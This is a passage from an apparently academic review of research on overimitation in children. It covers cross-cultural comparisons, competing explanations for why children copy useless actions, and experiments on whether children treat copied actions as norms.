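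Similar shares of German and Hai||om children overimitated at least once, but the German children who did so copied useless actions more persistently from one task to the next. *Revisiting an extant framework* (Fong, Nielsen and Legare, 2022) reports that the Hai||om children tended to overimitate only in tasks that involved a tool. Stengelin and colleagues concluded that culture may affect the degree of overimitation but not its kind.

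An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose ten children in each of two villages do four tasks, and seven in each village copy something useless at least once. In the first village, the seven copy on every task, making 28 instances. In the second, they copy on one task each, making seven. The villages have the same share of overimitators, but the first has four times as much overimitation. A researcher who used only one task could easily miss that difference, or could find a large difference in the share of overimitators because only children in the first village copied on that task.

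The Hai||om results therefore do not simply repeat the Aka results. Berl and Hewlett's rule also counted anyone who copied at least one useless action, and by that rule the Aka and Ngandu children did differ. An easier task might have brought the Aka children closer to the others, or the Aka and the Hai||om may really differ. Their shared history of hunting and gathering is no reason to expect their children to copy alike, and the label "hunter-gatherer" is an even less useful predictor given how readily San children copied on Nielsen's boxes.

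Results from Malaysia show the opposite pattern to those from the Aka. Frankie Fong and colleagues reported in 2021 that, when using tools on a puzzle box, children aged four to six from a rural indigenous community copied more faithfully than Malaysian children in a town or children in urban Australia. Faithful copying can include actions that are inefficient but work, so it isn't quite the same as copying more useless actions. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the idea that Western or urban life makes children copy closely.

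### Fiji, Peru and a second look a month later

Michelle Kline and colleagues (2020) tested 44 adults and 42 children in Yasawa, Fiji, and 48 adults and 47 children in Huatasani, Peru. The children were on average nine or ten years old. Participants watched a video of someone performing some useless actions while opening a puzzle box, then tried to open it themselves, and tried again a month later. The box could be opened in two ways, so the researchers could also tell whether people used the effective method they had seen.

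In Yasawa, the rate of copying useless actions rose through childhood and levelled off in adulthood, much as in Western samples. In Huatasani, the relationship between age and copying was curved, and adults copied less than any other group at either site. The Aka showed nearly the reverse pattern, with adults copying a lot and children copying little. So copying does not change with age in the same way in every society, and adult levels of copying also differ.

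The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. If Huatasani's adults had less schooling than today's children, or a different experience of visitors with videos, the curve could reflect a change between generations. Also, 34 of the 47 Peruvian children were boys, but only 15 of the 48 adults were men. This would matter if boys copy more than girls, as they did in one European study.

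At both sites, people performed fewer useless actions a month later, but they still opened the box and imitated the effective actions as much as before. Forgetting should have affected both kinds of action, so people seem to have dropped the useless ones selectively. But they had already opened the box themselves, and success gives people a good reason to remember what worked. Kline and colleagues took the decline as a sign that copying useless actions serves some short-term purpose and depends on the social setting of the demonstration. A test that ends two minutes after the demonstration can overestimate how much of the routine people will keep.

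### Boys and girls in France and Serbia

In the European study of boys and girls, Frick and colleagues gave 208 children aged 5 to 12 a tall glass jar instead of a puzzle box, along with a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string. Inside the jar was a small bucket holding a toy animal. To get the toy, the children had to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. About half the children lived in a medium-sized French city and the rest in a small town and a village in eastern Serbia, where families were poorer and far fewer had an internet connection.

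Only 67 children made a working hook within a minute. The other 141 then watched an adult make one, but the adult did not lift out the bucket. For 80 of these children, the adult first wrapped the string around the jar, which does nothing to help. Of those 80, 22 did the same before using the pipe cleaner. Of the 61 who had seen only the hook being made, one touched the string.

The overall rate of 28 per cent was low for children of this age, and it was almost identical in the two countries, at 12 of 43 French children and 10 of 37 Serbian children. The samples were too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points or so in either direction. The gap between the sexes was much bigger:

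| | Boys who copied | Girls who copied |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Serbia | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Both | 17 of 38 (45%) | 5 of 42 (12%) |

Frick and colleagues had not predicted that boys would copy more than girls. A preference for copying adults of their own sex does not seem to explain the difference, because boys copied more both in France, where the experimenter was a man, and in Serbia, where the experimenters were women. The researchers suggest that boys pay more attention to potential tools, so they were more likely to pick up the string. If so, the difference would reflect boys' interest in the string and pipe cleaners as much as their tendency to copy.

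It is too early to conclude that boys overimitate more than girls in general. Frick and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that about 60 per cent of studies did not mention sex in their results, and that none of the others reported a clear effect that could not be due to something else, such as the demonstrator's sex. Berl and Hewlett also found no sex difference among the Aka and Ngandu. Frick and colleagues' experiment left out everyone who had already made a hook, so it compared only boys and girls who had just failed. However, the sex difference appeared separately in two countries, and it would be easy to check because nearly every laboratory already records each child's sex.

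### Differences between tasks can look like differences between cultures

The French and Serbian children had all been to school, yet the share who copied was smaller than among the successful Aka children. This doesn't show that French children are less inclined to overimitate than Aka children, because the tasks were too different. In the jar task, the useless action involved a separate object, the children had just failed, and the adult asked them to try to get the reward out.

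In a later experiment with similar materials, reported in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, children copied a useless action more often when the adult used the same tool for both the useless and the useful action. The researchers think that when a tool works, everything done with it looks useful. But the useless action also changed, from circling the jar with string to making a loop in the pipe cleaner, and a loop looks rather like a hook. About 60 per cent of the studies that Frick and colleagues reviewed used Horner and Whiten's box, where the same stick is used for both kinds of action, so this design may have raised copying rates in much of the literature.

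The rate also varies among Western children. Stengelin, Schleihauf and colleagues (2022), in *Spreading the game*, screened 149 five-year-olds in a German city with two short tasks to find one group who always overimitated and one who never did. At least 32 children, more than a fifth, copied no useless action in either task, and another 33 copied in one task but not the other. The Aka children look so unusual because the British sample had no emulators at all, but that British result is itself at the extreme end of what Western children do.

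Copying also differs within countries, and a national average can hide much of that variation. Fong and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in the United States in which social pressure made Asian American children, but not white American children, more likely to treat an action as a convention to follow. *A cross-cultural comparison of children's imitative flexibility* (Clegg and Legare, 2016) reports both similarities and differences across cultures in how 142 children aged six to eight adapted their copying to different kinds of task.

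Marin and colleagues think inconsistent methods still limit what researchers can conclude from cross-cultural comparisons. They object in particular to scoring that leaves out the number and order of actions, which are central to many rituals. They also note that hardly any experiments involve actions with no visible result, such as an offering to ancestors, even though overimitation is supposed to help explain such practices. They propose a checklist for researchers that includes fitting the task to the children's own surroundings and reporting details such as how the experimenters answered children's questions.

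This advice is hard to follow because a task that suits Aka children may not suit children in Leipzig, and if each group gets its own task, their copying rates are no longer comparable. Using several tasks in every group would help, because a real difference between populations should show up on more than one of them.

A meta-analysis of 13 studies published from 2020 to 2022 found that age did not significantly predict overimitation, although individual experiments have repeatedly found that it rises through childhood. The pooled result is hard to interpret. With only 13 studies, differences between their tasks could easily have hidden an effect of age. The rise with age may also be less general than Western samples suggested, as one would expect from the results in Huatasani.

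### Three meanings of "universal"

In 2010, *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition* presented its results as the first indication that overimitation "may be a universal human trait". Berl and Hewlett objected that researchers had looked at too few cultures to say so. Andrew Whiten, who had helped to discover the phenomenon, had made the same objection in 2013. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what "universal" means. It could mean that every population contains people who overimitate, that all populations do so at similar rates, or that every human being can overimitate.

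**Every population contains overimitators.** The evidence supports this for every population discussed so far, including the Aka, among whom most adults and some children copied useless actions. These populations come from several parts of Africa, Europe, Australia, the Pacific and South America, and Berl and Hewlett add a sample of children from Colombo, Sri Lanka, but this is still a small share of the world's societies. The claim is also easy to satisfy, because one person copying one useless tap is enough. Even a study that found no overimitators would barely count against it. If one person in ten in a population overimitated, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about 12 per cent of the time.

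Populations probably don't all copy at similar rates. The best evidence comes from Fiji and Peru, where Kline and colleagues used the same procedure with about 90 people in each place and found different patterns of copying by age. Other evidence is that German children were more persistent than Hai||om children and that Aka children copied at a low rate, though the Aka result rests on few participants. The similar results for San, Aboriginal and urban Australian children show at most that some populations are alike on some tasks. It may not even make sense to give a population's copying rate without specifying the task, since the same children can copy more or less when the tool or the demonstrator changes.

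The results fit well with the claim that **all humans have the capacity to overimitate**, but they can't establish it. A person who leaves out the taps may be able to copy them but see no reason to, and this may have been true of the Aka children and the German five-year-olds who never overimitated. If an experimenter asked these children to do exactly what the adult did, most of them presumably could. That would show that they can remember and reproduce useless actions, but not that they would ever do so unasked, which is what makes overimitation interesting. The evidence is stronger for whole populations than for individuals, because foraging adults who had never been to school copied about as much as Western adults do.

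A capacity found everywhere need not be inborn. Nielsen and Tomaselli regard overimitation as an evolutionary adaptation, and they may be right. But children in every society grow up among adults who know more than they do and whose actions they often can't understand. If copying these adults usually helps, children everywhere could learn to do it, and learn sooner where it helps more.

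## Why do children copy actions they can see are useless?

Copying an adult can benefit a child in several ways, and researchers disagree about which of these benefits leads children to copy a useless action, such as tapping a box. The four main explanations make different predictions about when children will stop copying.

| Explanation | Why the child taps the box | When copying should drop |
|---|---|---|
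| Causal | The child thinks the taps help to open it | When the taps plainly can't affect the reward |
| Affiliative | The child wants to be like the adult, or to get on with the adult | When the adult leaves, or when the child dislikes the adult |
| Pedagogical | The child takes the demonstration as a lesson | When the adult gives no sign of teaching |
| Normative | The child thinks this is how one ought to open it | When nothing suggests that there is a right way |

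Lyons and colleagues propose the causal explanation, which they call automatic causal encoding. Children grow up surrounded by devices whose workings they can't see, so an adult's deliberate actions are a good guide to which steps matter. Adults use the same guide when they watch someone work an unfamiliar machine. Lyons and colleagues think children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be necessary, even when they could see that a step does nothing. A looser version, which Whiten and colleagues call "copy-all, refine later", doesn't require this false belief. The child copies everything because that usually works, and drops the useless parts with experience.

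The pedagogical explanation draws on Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy. They propose that children take eye contact and direct address as signs that an adult is teaching, and assume that whatever comes next is worth learning. The normative explanation rests mainly on experiments in which children object when a puppet leaves out the useless actions. The explanations can overlap, since a child might learn a rule from a teacher and then follow it to please the teacher.

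### Do children believe the useless actions work?

Lyons and colleagues tried to discourage copying as much as they could. They first trained 63 children aged three to five on eight familiar containers. The experimenter might tap a plastic jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask which of these actions he "had to" do. He gave children a lot of praise for saying that the feather tap was silly. Straight afterwards, he opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, adding a useless step. He told the child to get the toy turtle inside out however she wanted, and left the room.

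The children still copied the useless step, and those who had done best in training copied as often as the rest. Another 29 children also got a direct warning that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra", and were told to leave it out. They copied about as much as the first group. A child who only wanted to please the experimenter should have left the step out, as instructed.

The children also copied selectively. An adult rotated a cage on one object for no reason, and some children saw him turn it by an awkward handle on top. Of those who copied the rotation, 78 per cent found an easier grip. One would expect this if they thought the cage had to turn, but also if they thought turning it was simply the correct procedure.

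The best evidence for the causal explanation comes from an object called the Igloo, which had two halves and a removable connector. An adult performed a useless action on one half and took a toy turtle out of the other. The halves were joined for some children and separated by a gap for others. Even three-month-old infants are surprised when one object seems to affect another without touching it, so Lyons and colleagues reasoned that no child would believe the action could have an effect across the gap. Among 29 children, the odds of copying were about five times higher with the connector in place. Without it, children did not perform the useless action significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

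A wish to be like the adult can't explain this, because the adult did the same thing in both conditions. The normative explanation does better, since a child might think there is a proper way to open the Igloo and regard the detached half as a separate, unrelated object. The result is also fairly weak, with a p-value of .04 and 29 children divided between two conditions. Children do sometimes copy actions that touch nothing, such as the hand gestures that the bonobos ignored. The adult stayed in the room in that experiment but left in this one.

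In *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues, 2011), children raced an orang-utan puppet to retrieve a reward. They kept using the inefficient method even though it made them lose repeatedly. The causal explanation predicts this, since children who think a step is necessary won't skip it, even in a hurry. Hoehl and colleagues suggest instead that the children thought everyone, including the orang-utan, ought to use this method, and were playing fair. The race can't distinguish between these explanations because either belief would lead a child to keep using the inefficient method.

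Asking children what they think is more informative. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked five-year-olds, before their turn, whether they would perform the useless action and why. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the children could explain the necessary action well, but many of those who planned to perform the useless one said they didn't know why. Marsh and colleagues report that only about 10 per cent gave a causal reason. Young children may hold beliefs they can't put into words, so these answers don't refute the idea that they falsely believe the action is needed. But many of the children were unsure whether it was needed, which fits "copy-all, refine later" better than it fits a firm false belief.

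Marsh and colleagues used objects so simple that there was hardly anything to misunderstand. For example, the adult tapped the lid of a box twice with a finger before lifting it, or turned a block all the way round before stacking it. The children, aged five to eight, were told to be as quick as they could, but 62 per cent of them copied at least one of the five useless actions. Afterwards the children rated the actions on a five-point scale from sensible, shown as a smartly dressed man, to silly, shown as a clown. On all five tasks, they rated the useless action as sillier than the useful one, by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points.

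The children also rated the useless actions they had copied as sillier than the ones they had left out, which is the reverse of what the causal explanation predicts. This result is borderline (p = .05), and the children gave their ratings after the copying, so performing an action may have made its pointlessness obvious. The finding that children copy things they consider silly is better supported, at least for this age group. Marsh and colleagues point out that the evidence for the causal explanation comes from children under five, and suggest that false beliefs may matter more at that age and social motives later.

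Hoehl and colleagues describe two studies by Mark Nielsen's group in which an adult performed the useless action after reaching the goal, or with no goal at all. Children copied it at high rates. Even a child who trusts adults completely should be able to work out that tapping a box after it is open cannot have helped to open it.

### What happens when children know a quicker way

If children copy useless steps because they are confused about how a box opens, they should stop after seeing someone open it without those steps. Two experiments with five-year-olds, summarised by Hoehl and colleagues, tested this by having two adults open the same box in different ways. The children then took their turn alone.

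In the first study (Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues, 2014), a friendly, communicative adult got a reward from a box using some unnecessary actions, and the children copied them. A second adult then got the reward without those actions. When the second adult was also communicative, the children readily switched to the shorter method. When the second adult did not communicate with them, they kept performing the unnecessary actions. If they did so because they believed the actions were needed, that belief was remarkably resistant to evidence.

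Schleihauf, Graetz and colleagues (2018) reversed the order, showing children the short way first. On their first turn, these children performed no useless actions, fewer than children who had seen no demonstration. When a second adult then showed them the long way, a few began performing some of the useless actions, but the overall rate rose only to that of children who explored the box by themselves.

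By the end, the children in both experiments had seen both methods and so knew much the same about the box, but they had seen the methods in a different order. Hoehl and colleagues think the first demonstration affects what children take the task to be. On their account, children who see the short method first think the task is to get the reward, while those who see the long method first think it is to do things as the adult did. A simpler possibility is that the children stuck with the first method out of habit, since they had already succeeded with it once. But habit doesn't explain why, in the 2014 experiment, a communicative adult could get them to switch methods and an uncommunicative one could not.

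Children who work out a solution for themselves also tend to copy less. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) found that five-year-olds who had first explored a box themselves were later less likely to adopt useless actions than those who had first watched a puppet demonstrate it. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that 69 per cent of the 131 nine- and ten-year-olds in a hook-making task got the sticker out of the bottle before they saw any demonstration, and that these children copied less than those who had failed. However, the ten San children at Platfontein who had opened every box by hand then copied everything. Knowing how an object works seems to make children less willing to copy, but doesn't reliably stop them.

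### The effect of being observed

In Nielsen and Blank (2011), four- and five-year-olds watched two adults get a toy out of a box, one with useless actions and one without. One adult then left the room, and the other handed the child the box. As Hoehl and colleagues describe it, the children performed the useless actions if the adult who had used them stayed, but not if that adult had left.

The causal explanation can account for this result only with great difficulty, because every child had seen the same two demonstrations, and a child's beliefs about how a box works should not depend on who is standing next to it. The experiment doesn't show what the children wanted from the adult who stayed. They may have wanted to be like that person or to avoid being corrected, or they may have thought that when you are with someone, you do things their way.

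An adult's presence also affects copying among children outside the West. In 2019, Stengelin and colleagues reported on 125 children aged three to eight from urban Germany and two rural Namibian populations, the Hai||om and the Ovambo. In all three populations, children copied more actions when the adult who had demonstrated them was present than when the adult was absent. The researchers concluded that a social motive underlies overimitation across cultures. This finding is important because populations could copy at the same rate for different reasons, but here the adult's presence had the same effect in each.

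Yet the study also measured social motivation separately, by how much the children tried to draw the adult back into an interaction, and this was unrelated to how much they copied. If children copy in order to bond with adults, those who most want the adult's company should presumably copy most. One measure from one session may be too crude to detect this. Still, the result fits a pattern in which being observed clearly affects copying, while the effect of liking the demonstrator is much less certain.

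Marsh and colleagues found that children who watched an adult demonstrate in person copied an average of 2.9 out of five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for children who watched her on video. Very young children learn less from screens, but that handicap reportedly fades by about age three, so Marsh and colleagues attribute the gap to the chance of interacting with a real person. In the hook-making task, however, it made no difference whether the demonstrator smiled at the end or kept a neutral face. That demonstrator was a stranger on video, though, and a smile from someone the child will never meet is a weak test of affiliation.

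The most direct support for affiliation as a motive comes from Over and Carpenter (2009), who found that children copied more closely after watching a scene in which others left someone out. This makes sense if children copy to secure their place in a group. But the study's score combined one useless action with the choice of tool and the number of useful actions, so it doesn't isolate overimitation.

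### Do children need to be taught?

Some evidence from infants supports natural pedagogy. In a 2007 study by Brugger and colleagues, 14- to 16-month-olds copied an unnecessary action more often when the adult first looked at them and made a relevant comment than when the adult looked at the wall and said something irrelevant. Marsh and colleagues note that the study didn't test the look and the comment separately, and that both cues came at the start, so the cues may only have made the infants pay attention.

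Marsh and colleagues tested the effect of eye contact alone. The adult looked up at the child for about a second just before either the useless action or a useful one. If eye contact marks an action as something to learn, a look before the useless action should have increased copying. It made no difference overall, and among the older children it reduced copying. One explanation they suggest is that the look drew attention to the useless action and prompted the children to think about it.

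In Hoehl's 2014 experiment, children gave up useless actions after a second adult showed them a quicker way, but only if that adult engaged with them. Teaching cues therefore seem to matter when children are shown an alternative, though *Carry-over effects of tool functionality* takes this line of research to show that such cues don't influence overimitation by themselves, so an adult need not be communicative for the copying to start. Marin and colleagues cite a related 2025 finding by Hu and Li that an efficient demonstration by a robot failed to reduce overimitation in five- and six-year-olds. A child who has learned a routine from a person may want a person to confirm that it is all right to drop it.

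The clearest evidence that copying doesn't depend on teaching comes from the visitors to Edinburgh Zoo, who copied the useless actions of a woman opening a box. She didn't address or look at anyone, or offer to show them anything. She used the box once, laughed at the note she found in it, put it back and moved on. Csibra and Gergely's theory may still describe how children learn from adults who do teach them, but it can't be the main explanation for overimitation.

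### Is it only a game?

Hoehl and colleagues take seriously the objection that overimitation is mainly a product of laboratory testing. They point out that the test is a special occasion with a friendly adult, that nothing bad happens to children who are slow, and that children may want to prove they were paying attention. Children also read a lot into an adult's behaviour. Preschoolers who are asked the same question twice often change their answer, apparently because they assume the adult wouldn't ask again if the first answer had been what she wanted. Children might similarly take an adult's very deliberate but pointless action as a hint.

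Playfulness seems to add to the effect. *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* reports an experiment in which children passed a routine along a chain. Hoehl and colleagues note that the useless actions survived better when an adult had first introduced them playfully than seriously. If many children treat the puzzle box as a game, then tapping it isn't inefficient, because the tapping is part of the game, as hopping is part of hopscotch.

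In 2007, Lyons and colleagues tested whether children would keep copying useless steps once they believed the experiment was over. The experimenter announced that the study had ended and gave the child a prize. An assistant then brought the puzzle objects back in, supposedly for the next participant. The experimenter pretended to remember that the assistant had earlier forgotten to put the toy turtles back inside, said he was in a rush, and asked the child to check for him. Nobody appeared to be watching, and the quickest way to check was to skip the useless steps.

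Many children performed the useless actions anyway. In McGuigan and Robertson (2015), however, most three- and four-year-olds overimitated during the experiment, but they switched to the efficient method once the experimenter said it was over.

The two results are closer than they look. On one of Lyons's three objects, copying fell sharply after the supposed end of the study, though the children still worked the useless part about four times as often as children who had never seen a demonstration. On a second object, the fall just missed statistical significance (the reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about .07). Only the third object showed little sign of a decline. Both studies therefore suggest that ending the session reduces copying, but they differ in how much remains. The decline is a problem for the causal explanation even in Lyons's own data, because children who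 think the taps open the box have no reason to stop when the session ends, whereas children who see the taps as part of a game do.

The zoo experiment had no announced session, and when Whiten and colleagues questioned the 221 visitors afterwards, none said they had realised they were in an experiment or being observed. The age groups did not differ significantly, so adults copied about as much as children aged four to nine. Visitors also copied how the useless action was done. The woman had either pushed or dragged the bolt out of the way, and 78 of the 84 people who moved it used the method they had seen.

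Whiten and colleagues think this result favours "copy-all, refine later". The woman had walked off, so there was nobody to bond with or obey, and one stranger doing something once is weak evidence of a custom. Strict automatic encoding fits less well because it doesn't easily explain why 16 of the 100 people who had watched her left out the useless actions entirely.

But the zoo experiment doesn't rule out play, because the box stood among puzzles and games in an area meant for trying things out. Visitors might well have assumed that the exhibit had a procedure they were supposed to follow. The only prize was a laminated note, and nobody was in a hurry to get it. A better test of whether people overimitate in earnest would use a task whose result they care about, such as opening a locker with their coat in it at closing time.

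In *Watch me*, Bach and Pauen (2026) found that normative language, such as telling a child that this is how it should be done, affected preschoolers' overimitation in the laboratory but not at home. Children may still overimitate at home, but a result about what increases copying may hold only in the setting where researchers found it. This is a concern for the debate over explanations, because nearly all of the evidence consists of such results. Marin and colleagues add that rewards could also be distorting the results. Experimenters often don't say whether a child can keep the toy, or whether getting it depends on doing the task properly, and a child who is unsure might copy everything to be safe.

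### Two ways of copying

None of the four explanations accounts for all of these findings. The causal one does not easily explain why children copy whoever stays in the room, and the social ones do not easily explain the effect of the gap in the Igloo. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested a proposal meant to explain both.

They suggest that children copy in two ways. Children quickly copy useless actions that look like ordinary useful ones, such as pressing a button on the box that holds the reward, without asking what the actions are for. But they stop and think when an action, such as clapping, obviously can't affect the reward, or when they discover a second way to open the box. Whether they then copy depends on their social motives. On this view, Nielsen and Blank's children were choosing between people because they had seen two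 methods, while most of Lyons's children weren't choosing because they had seen only one.

The experiment involved 89 children in a German city, most of them five years old. Sixty-one of them sat drawing with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Then either the unkind adult or the kind one showed the child a long way to get a marble out of a transparent box. She clapped, pushed a lever on top of the box, tapped a magnetic rod on her palm, pressed a button on the side and used the rod to pull out the marble. After the child had a turn alone, the other adult demonstrated the short way, using only the rod, and the child had another turn alone. The remaining 28 children received the box without a demonstration.

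If the proposal is right, the children were at first copying without thinking, so they should have copied both adults equally. After seeing the short way, they should have kept doing the useless actions only if they had learned them from the kind adult. The table gives the number of children who performed each useless action on the first turn.

| Useless action | No demonstration (28 children) | Shown by the unkind adult (33) | Shown by the kind adult (28) |
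|---|---|---|---|
| Clap | 0 | 4 (12%) | 6 (21%) |
| Tap the rod on the palm | 0 | 8 (24%) | 15 (54%) |
| Push the lever | 14 (50%) | 19 (58%) | 16 (57%) |
| Press the button | 3 (11%) | 22 (67%) | 23 (82%) |

The children copied an average of 2.1 useless actions from the kind adult and 1.6 from the bully, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of them pressed a useless button because the bully had pressed it, which counts against the idea that children copy only people they want to be close to. The result for the lever is much less informative, since half of the children pushed it without having seen anyone do so.

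On the second turn, the averages fell to 1.2 for children who had learned the long way from the kind adult and 1.0 for those who had learned it from the unkind one. Children with no demonstration averaged 0.6. Only the kind adult's group was still significantly above that level, which Schleihauf and Hoehl take as support for their proposal. But the proposal predicts that copying should fall further in the unkind adult's group, and when they tested this directly they found no sign of it (p = .51). They acknowledge this and suggest that the children might have stayed more loyal to the kind adult if she had remained in the room. Even so, the phrase "Evidence for" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the support for the proposal.

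In the table, most of the difference between the two adults on the first turn comes from tapping the rod on the palm, which touches nothing on the box. The proposal implies that children should think about such an action straight away, so the adult's character should affect whether they copy it, and should matter much less for pressing the button. The results tentatively fit this prediction, though the published analysis doesn't pursue it. This pattern was picked out after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it, and clapping, which should follow the same pattern, shows only a small difference.

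Other studies have found that the demonstrator's character matters little. Schleihauf and Hoehl cite an experiment in which it had no effect on copying among children aged four to eight in Brisbane and in Borroloola, in northern Australia, although the children in Borroloola copied more closely than those in Brisbane. Cues that ought to suggest a convention don't always increase copying either. Rizvanović and colleagues found that 101 children aged three to six copied a useless action about equally whether one adult or two adults together had demonstrated it. They had expected more copying after the joint demonstration, since it might look more like a shared custom. The box was opaque, though, so the children may have been trying to learn how it worked.

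Another weakness of the two-process proposal is that it can explain almost any result. Researchers can attribute copying a disliked adult to the quick, unthinking process and not copying to deliberate thought. Testing the proposal requires a way to tell which process is at work without relying on whether the child copied. Schleihauf and Hoehl name time pressure and mental effort as conditions that should favour the quick process, so an experimenter could give children something to remember while they open the box. If the proposal is right, children should then copy the button press at least as often as before, and the difference in how often they copy kind and unkind demonstrators should shrink. If distracted children forget the button instead, the quick process is probably not as automatic as the proposal assumes.

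## When does a copied action become a rule for everyone?

A child who taps a box only because the adult did looks the same to a researcher as a child who thinks everyone has to tap it. But only the second child should think a friend who skips the tapping has made a mistake.

Asking children why they copy an action is one way to tell whether they see it as a norm or copy it out of habit. In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson found that many five-year-olds couldn't say why they planned to perform a useless action. They concluded that children don't know what the action is for but have learned that it should be done. People follow many norms without knowing their purpose, such as putting the fork on the left. But "I don't know" is weak evidence of a norm, since a child who copies out of habit might say the same.

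### Correcting a puppet

Better evidence comes from third-party protest, in which a child objects when someone else leaves out the useless action. Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance*, found that preschoolers objected in this way. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, then tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games.

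In one game, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, which had no effect, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. She introduced the game to some children with a conventional framing, which presents the whole routine as an activity with its own name. She first showed them the bell ringing, then said she would show them something else, called "daxing". With the others, she used an instrumental framing and said only that she was going to ring the bells.

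After the child's turn, a puppet that had missed the demonstration played twice, once with the useless action and once without it. The game worked both times. The child then had another turn.

All 95 children copied a useless action at least once on their first turns, and all but one did so again after seeing a puppet succeed without it. When the puppet left the action out, children protested in 29 per cent of trials, and about half of the children protested at least once. They hardly ever objected when the puppet included it. In 84 per cent of the clear protests, children used normative language such as "No, you must do it like this".

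After each of the puppet's turns, the experimenter also asked whether it had played correctly. A child who thinks the useless action is required should answer "wrong" when the puppet skips it and "correct" when the puppet performs it. Guessing would produce this pair of answers a quarter of the time. Five-year-olds gave it more often than that under both framings. Three-year-olds did not, and mostly called both versions correct. Keupp and colleagues suggest the question may have been too hard for them, because in earlier research children of this age protested at mistakes they failed to identify when asked.

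Children copied about equally under the two framings, but they protested more when the experimenter had called the game "daxing". The effect was small, accounting for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in protest. The made-up name and the early look at the result always came together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them increased protest.

Some children protested even under the instrumental framing. Keupp and colleagues suggest that children may have a "promiscuous normativity", a readiness to see norms where there are none. But about half of the children never protested, although they had all copied the action. They may have considered it optional, been shy, or thought that correcting the puppet was the experimenter's job. The protest rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many children believed in a norm.

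### Two descriptions of the same routine

Keupp and colleagues explain these results by dividing the routine into a useless action (A), a necessary action (B) and an effect (E). In the bell game, A is turning the clock hand, B is lifting the barriers and E is the bell ringing. A child can see that B alone produces E, but can still describe the adult's behavior in two ways.

- If the activity is "get E", then B is enough and anyone may drop A.
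- If the activity is "do A-B-E", then anyone who leaves out A has done it wrong.

In football, how players move the ball matters as well as where it ends up. Carrying it might be the quickest way to get it over the goal line, but that isn't playing football. Players know they could use their hands, but they kick the ball because they are playing under the rules.

The explanations of overimitation can predict the same copying, but they make different predictions about what happens after a puppet produces the effect without the useless action.

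| What the child thinks | Keeps copying A? | Objects that the puppet left out A? |
|---|---|---|
| A helps to cause E | No | No |
| I want to be like the adult | Yes | No |
| The activity is A-B-E | Yes | Yes |

A child who thought that turning the clock hand helped to ring the bell might object while the puppet was playing. Once the bell rang without that step, the child would learn that the clock hand didn't matter and have no reason to complain. The researchers therefore separately counted protests made after the bell rang. Children did protest at that point, and more often under the conventional framing.

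Wanting to be like the adult doesn't explain the protests either, because it gives the child a reason to perform A but no reason to care whether a puppet does. A boy who wears the same scarf as his older brother doesn't usually tell strangers to wear one. The affiliative explanation predicts protest only if we also assume that everybody ought to be like the adult, which is already a norm.

The results mostly match the last row of the table, except that children copied less on their second turns than on their first, which "the activity is A-B-E" does not predict. Some children may have learned from the puppet that the action was unnecessary, or the puppet's example may have made leaving it out seem acceptable.

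The causal explanation could still be correct if children believed that A had some invisible effect, as people who perform a ritual may believe that it pleases a god. Keupp and colleagues consider this far-fetched, because the games didn't look much like rituals and nothing else suggests that the children had magical beliefs about them.

If children really use both descriptions, the same child should be able to switch between them. Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Over-imitation is not automatic* with 32 children aged about four and a half. In one task, the experimenter put two loose pieces into a puzzle. She then demonstrated "daxing", which meant performing a useless action, taking a Velcro strip off a transparent cup and turning the cup over to get another piece. She then asked the child either to dax or to find a puzzle piece.

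Children performed the useless action in 74 per cent of trials when asked to dax, compared with 29 per cent when asked only for the result. Of the 29 children who completed every trial, 16 never performed the action when asked only for the result. There were 17 exceptions, and in six of these the child explained that they were daxing.

Children could not have done this just by matching each request to something they had watched, because they had never seen anyone open a cup without the useless action, A. They had to remove A from the routine themselves. A false belief about the cups also seems unlikely to explain the difference, since the demonstration was the same whichever request followed. However, the experimenter had told the children at the start that she would sometimes do "extra and silly" things. She did this to stop them from copying everything, but the warning may also have encouraged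 them to leave out A when only the result mattered.

A second experiment measured protest in 30 other children. The puppet always left out the useless action, but first it said either that it was going to dax or that it was not and would just collect a piece. Seven of 15 children protested at least once when it had said it would dax, and two of 15 when it had said it would not. The published p-value is just under .05, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about .11. The difference is clearer for protests after the puppet had succeeded, which occurred in 18 per cent of trials in the first condition and 2 per cent in the second.

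The puppet's announcement complicates this result. A puppet that says it will dax and then doesn't has said something false, and children might correct it as they would correct someone who said they would hop and then walked. To make that correction, children would have to think the useless action is part of what "daxing" means, but they wouldn't have to think people ought to do it.

Children who copied more were no more likely to protest, which is surprising if a belief in a norm causes both copying and protest. But the experiment could easily have missed such a link. It had only 15 children in each condition, and they copied in 85 per cent of trials, so their copying scores had little room to vary.

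### When following the rule does harm

People usually drop a convention when following it would hurt someone. A host may insist that guests take off their shoes, but not if there is broken glass on the floor. In a 2016 experiment, Keupp, Bancken and colleagues tested whether children make similar exceptions. The useless action in their experiment sometimes destroyed someone else's valuable item.

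When the action was destructive rather than harmless, children copied it significantly less often and criticised others less for leaving it out. They still copied the destructive action more often under the conventional framing than under the instrumental one. For at least some children, then, "this is how it's done" was still a reason to copy the action despite the damage.

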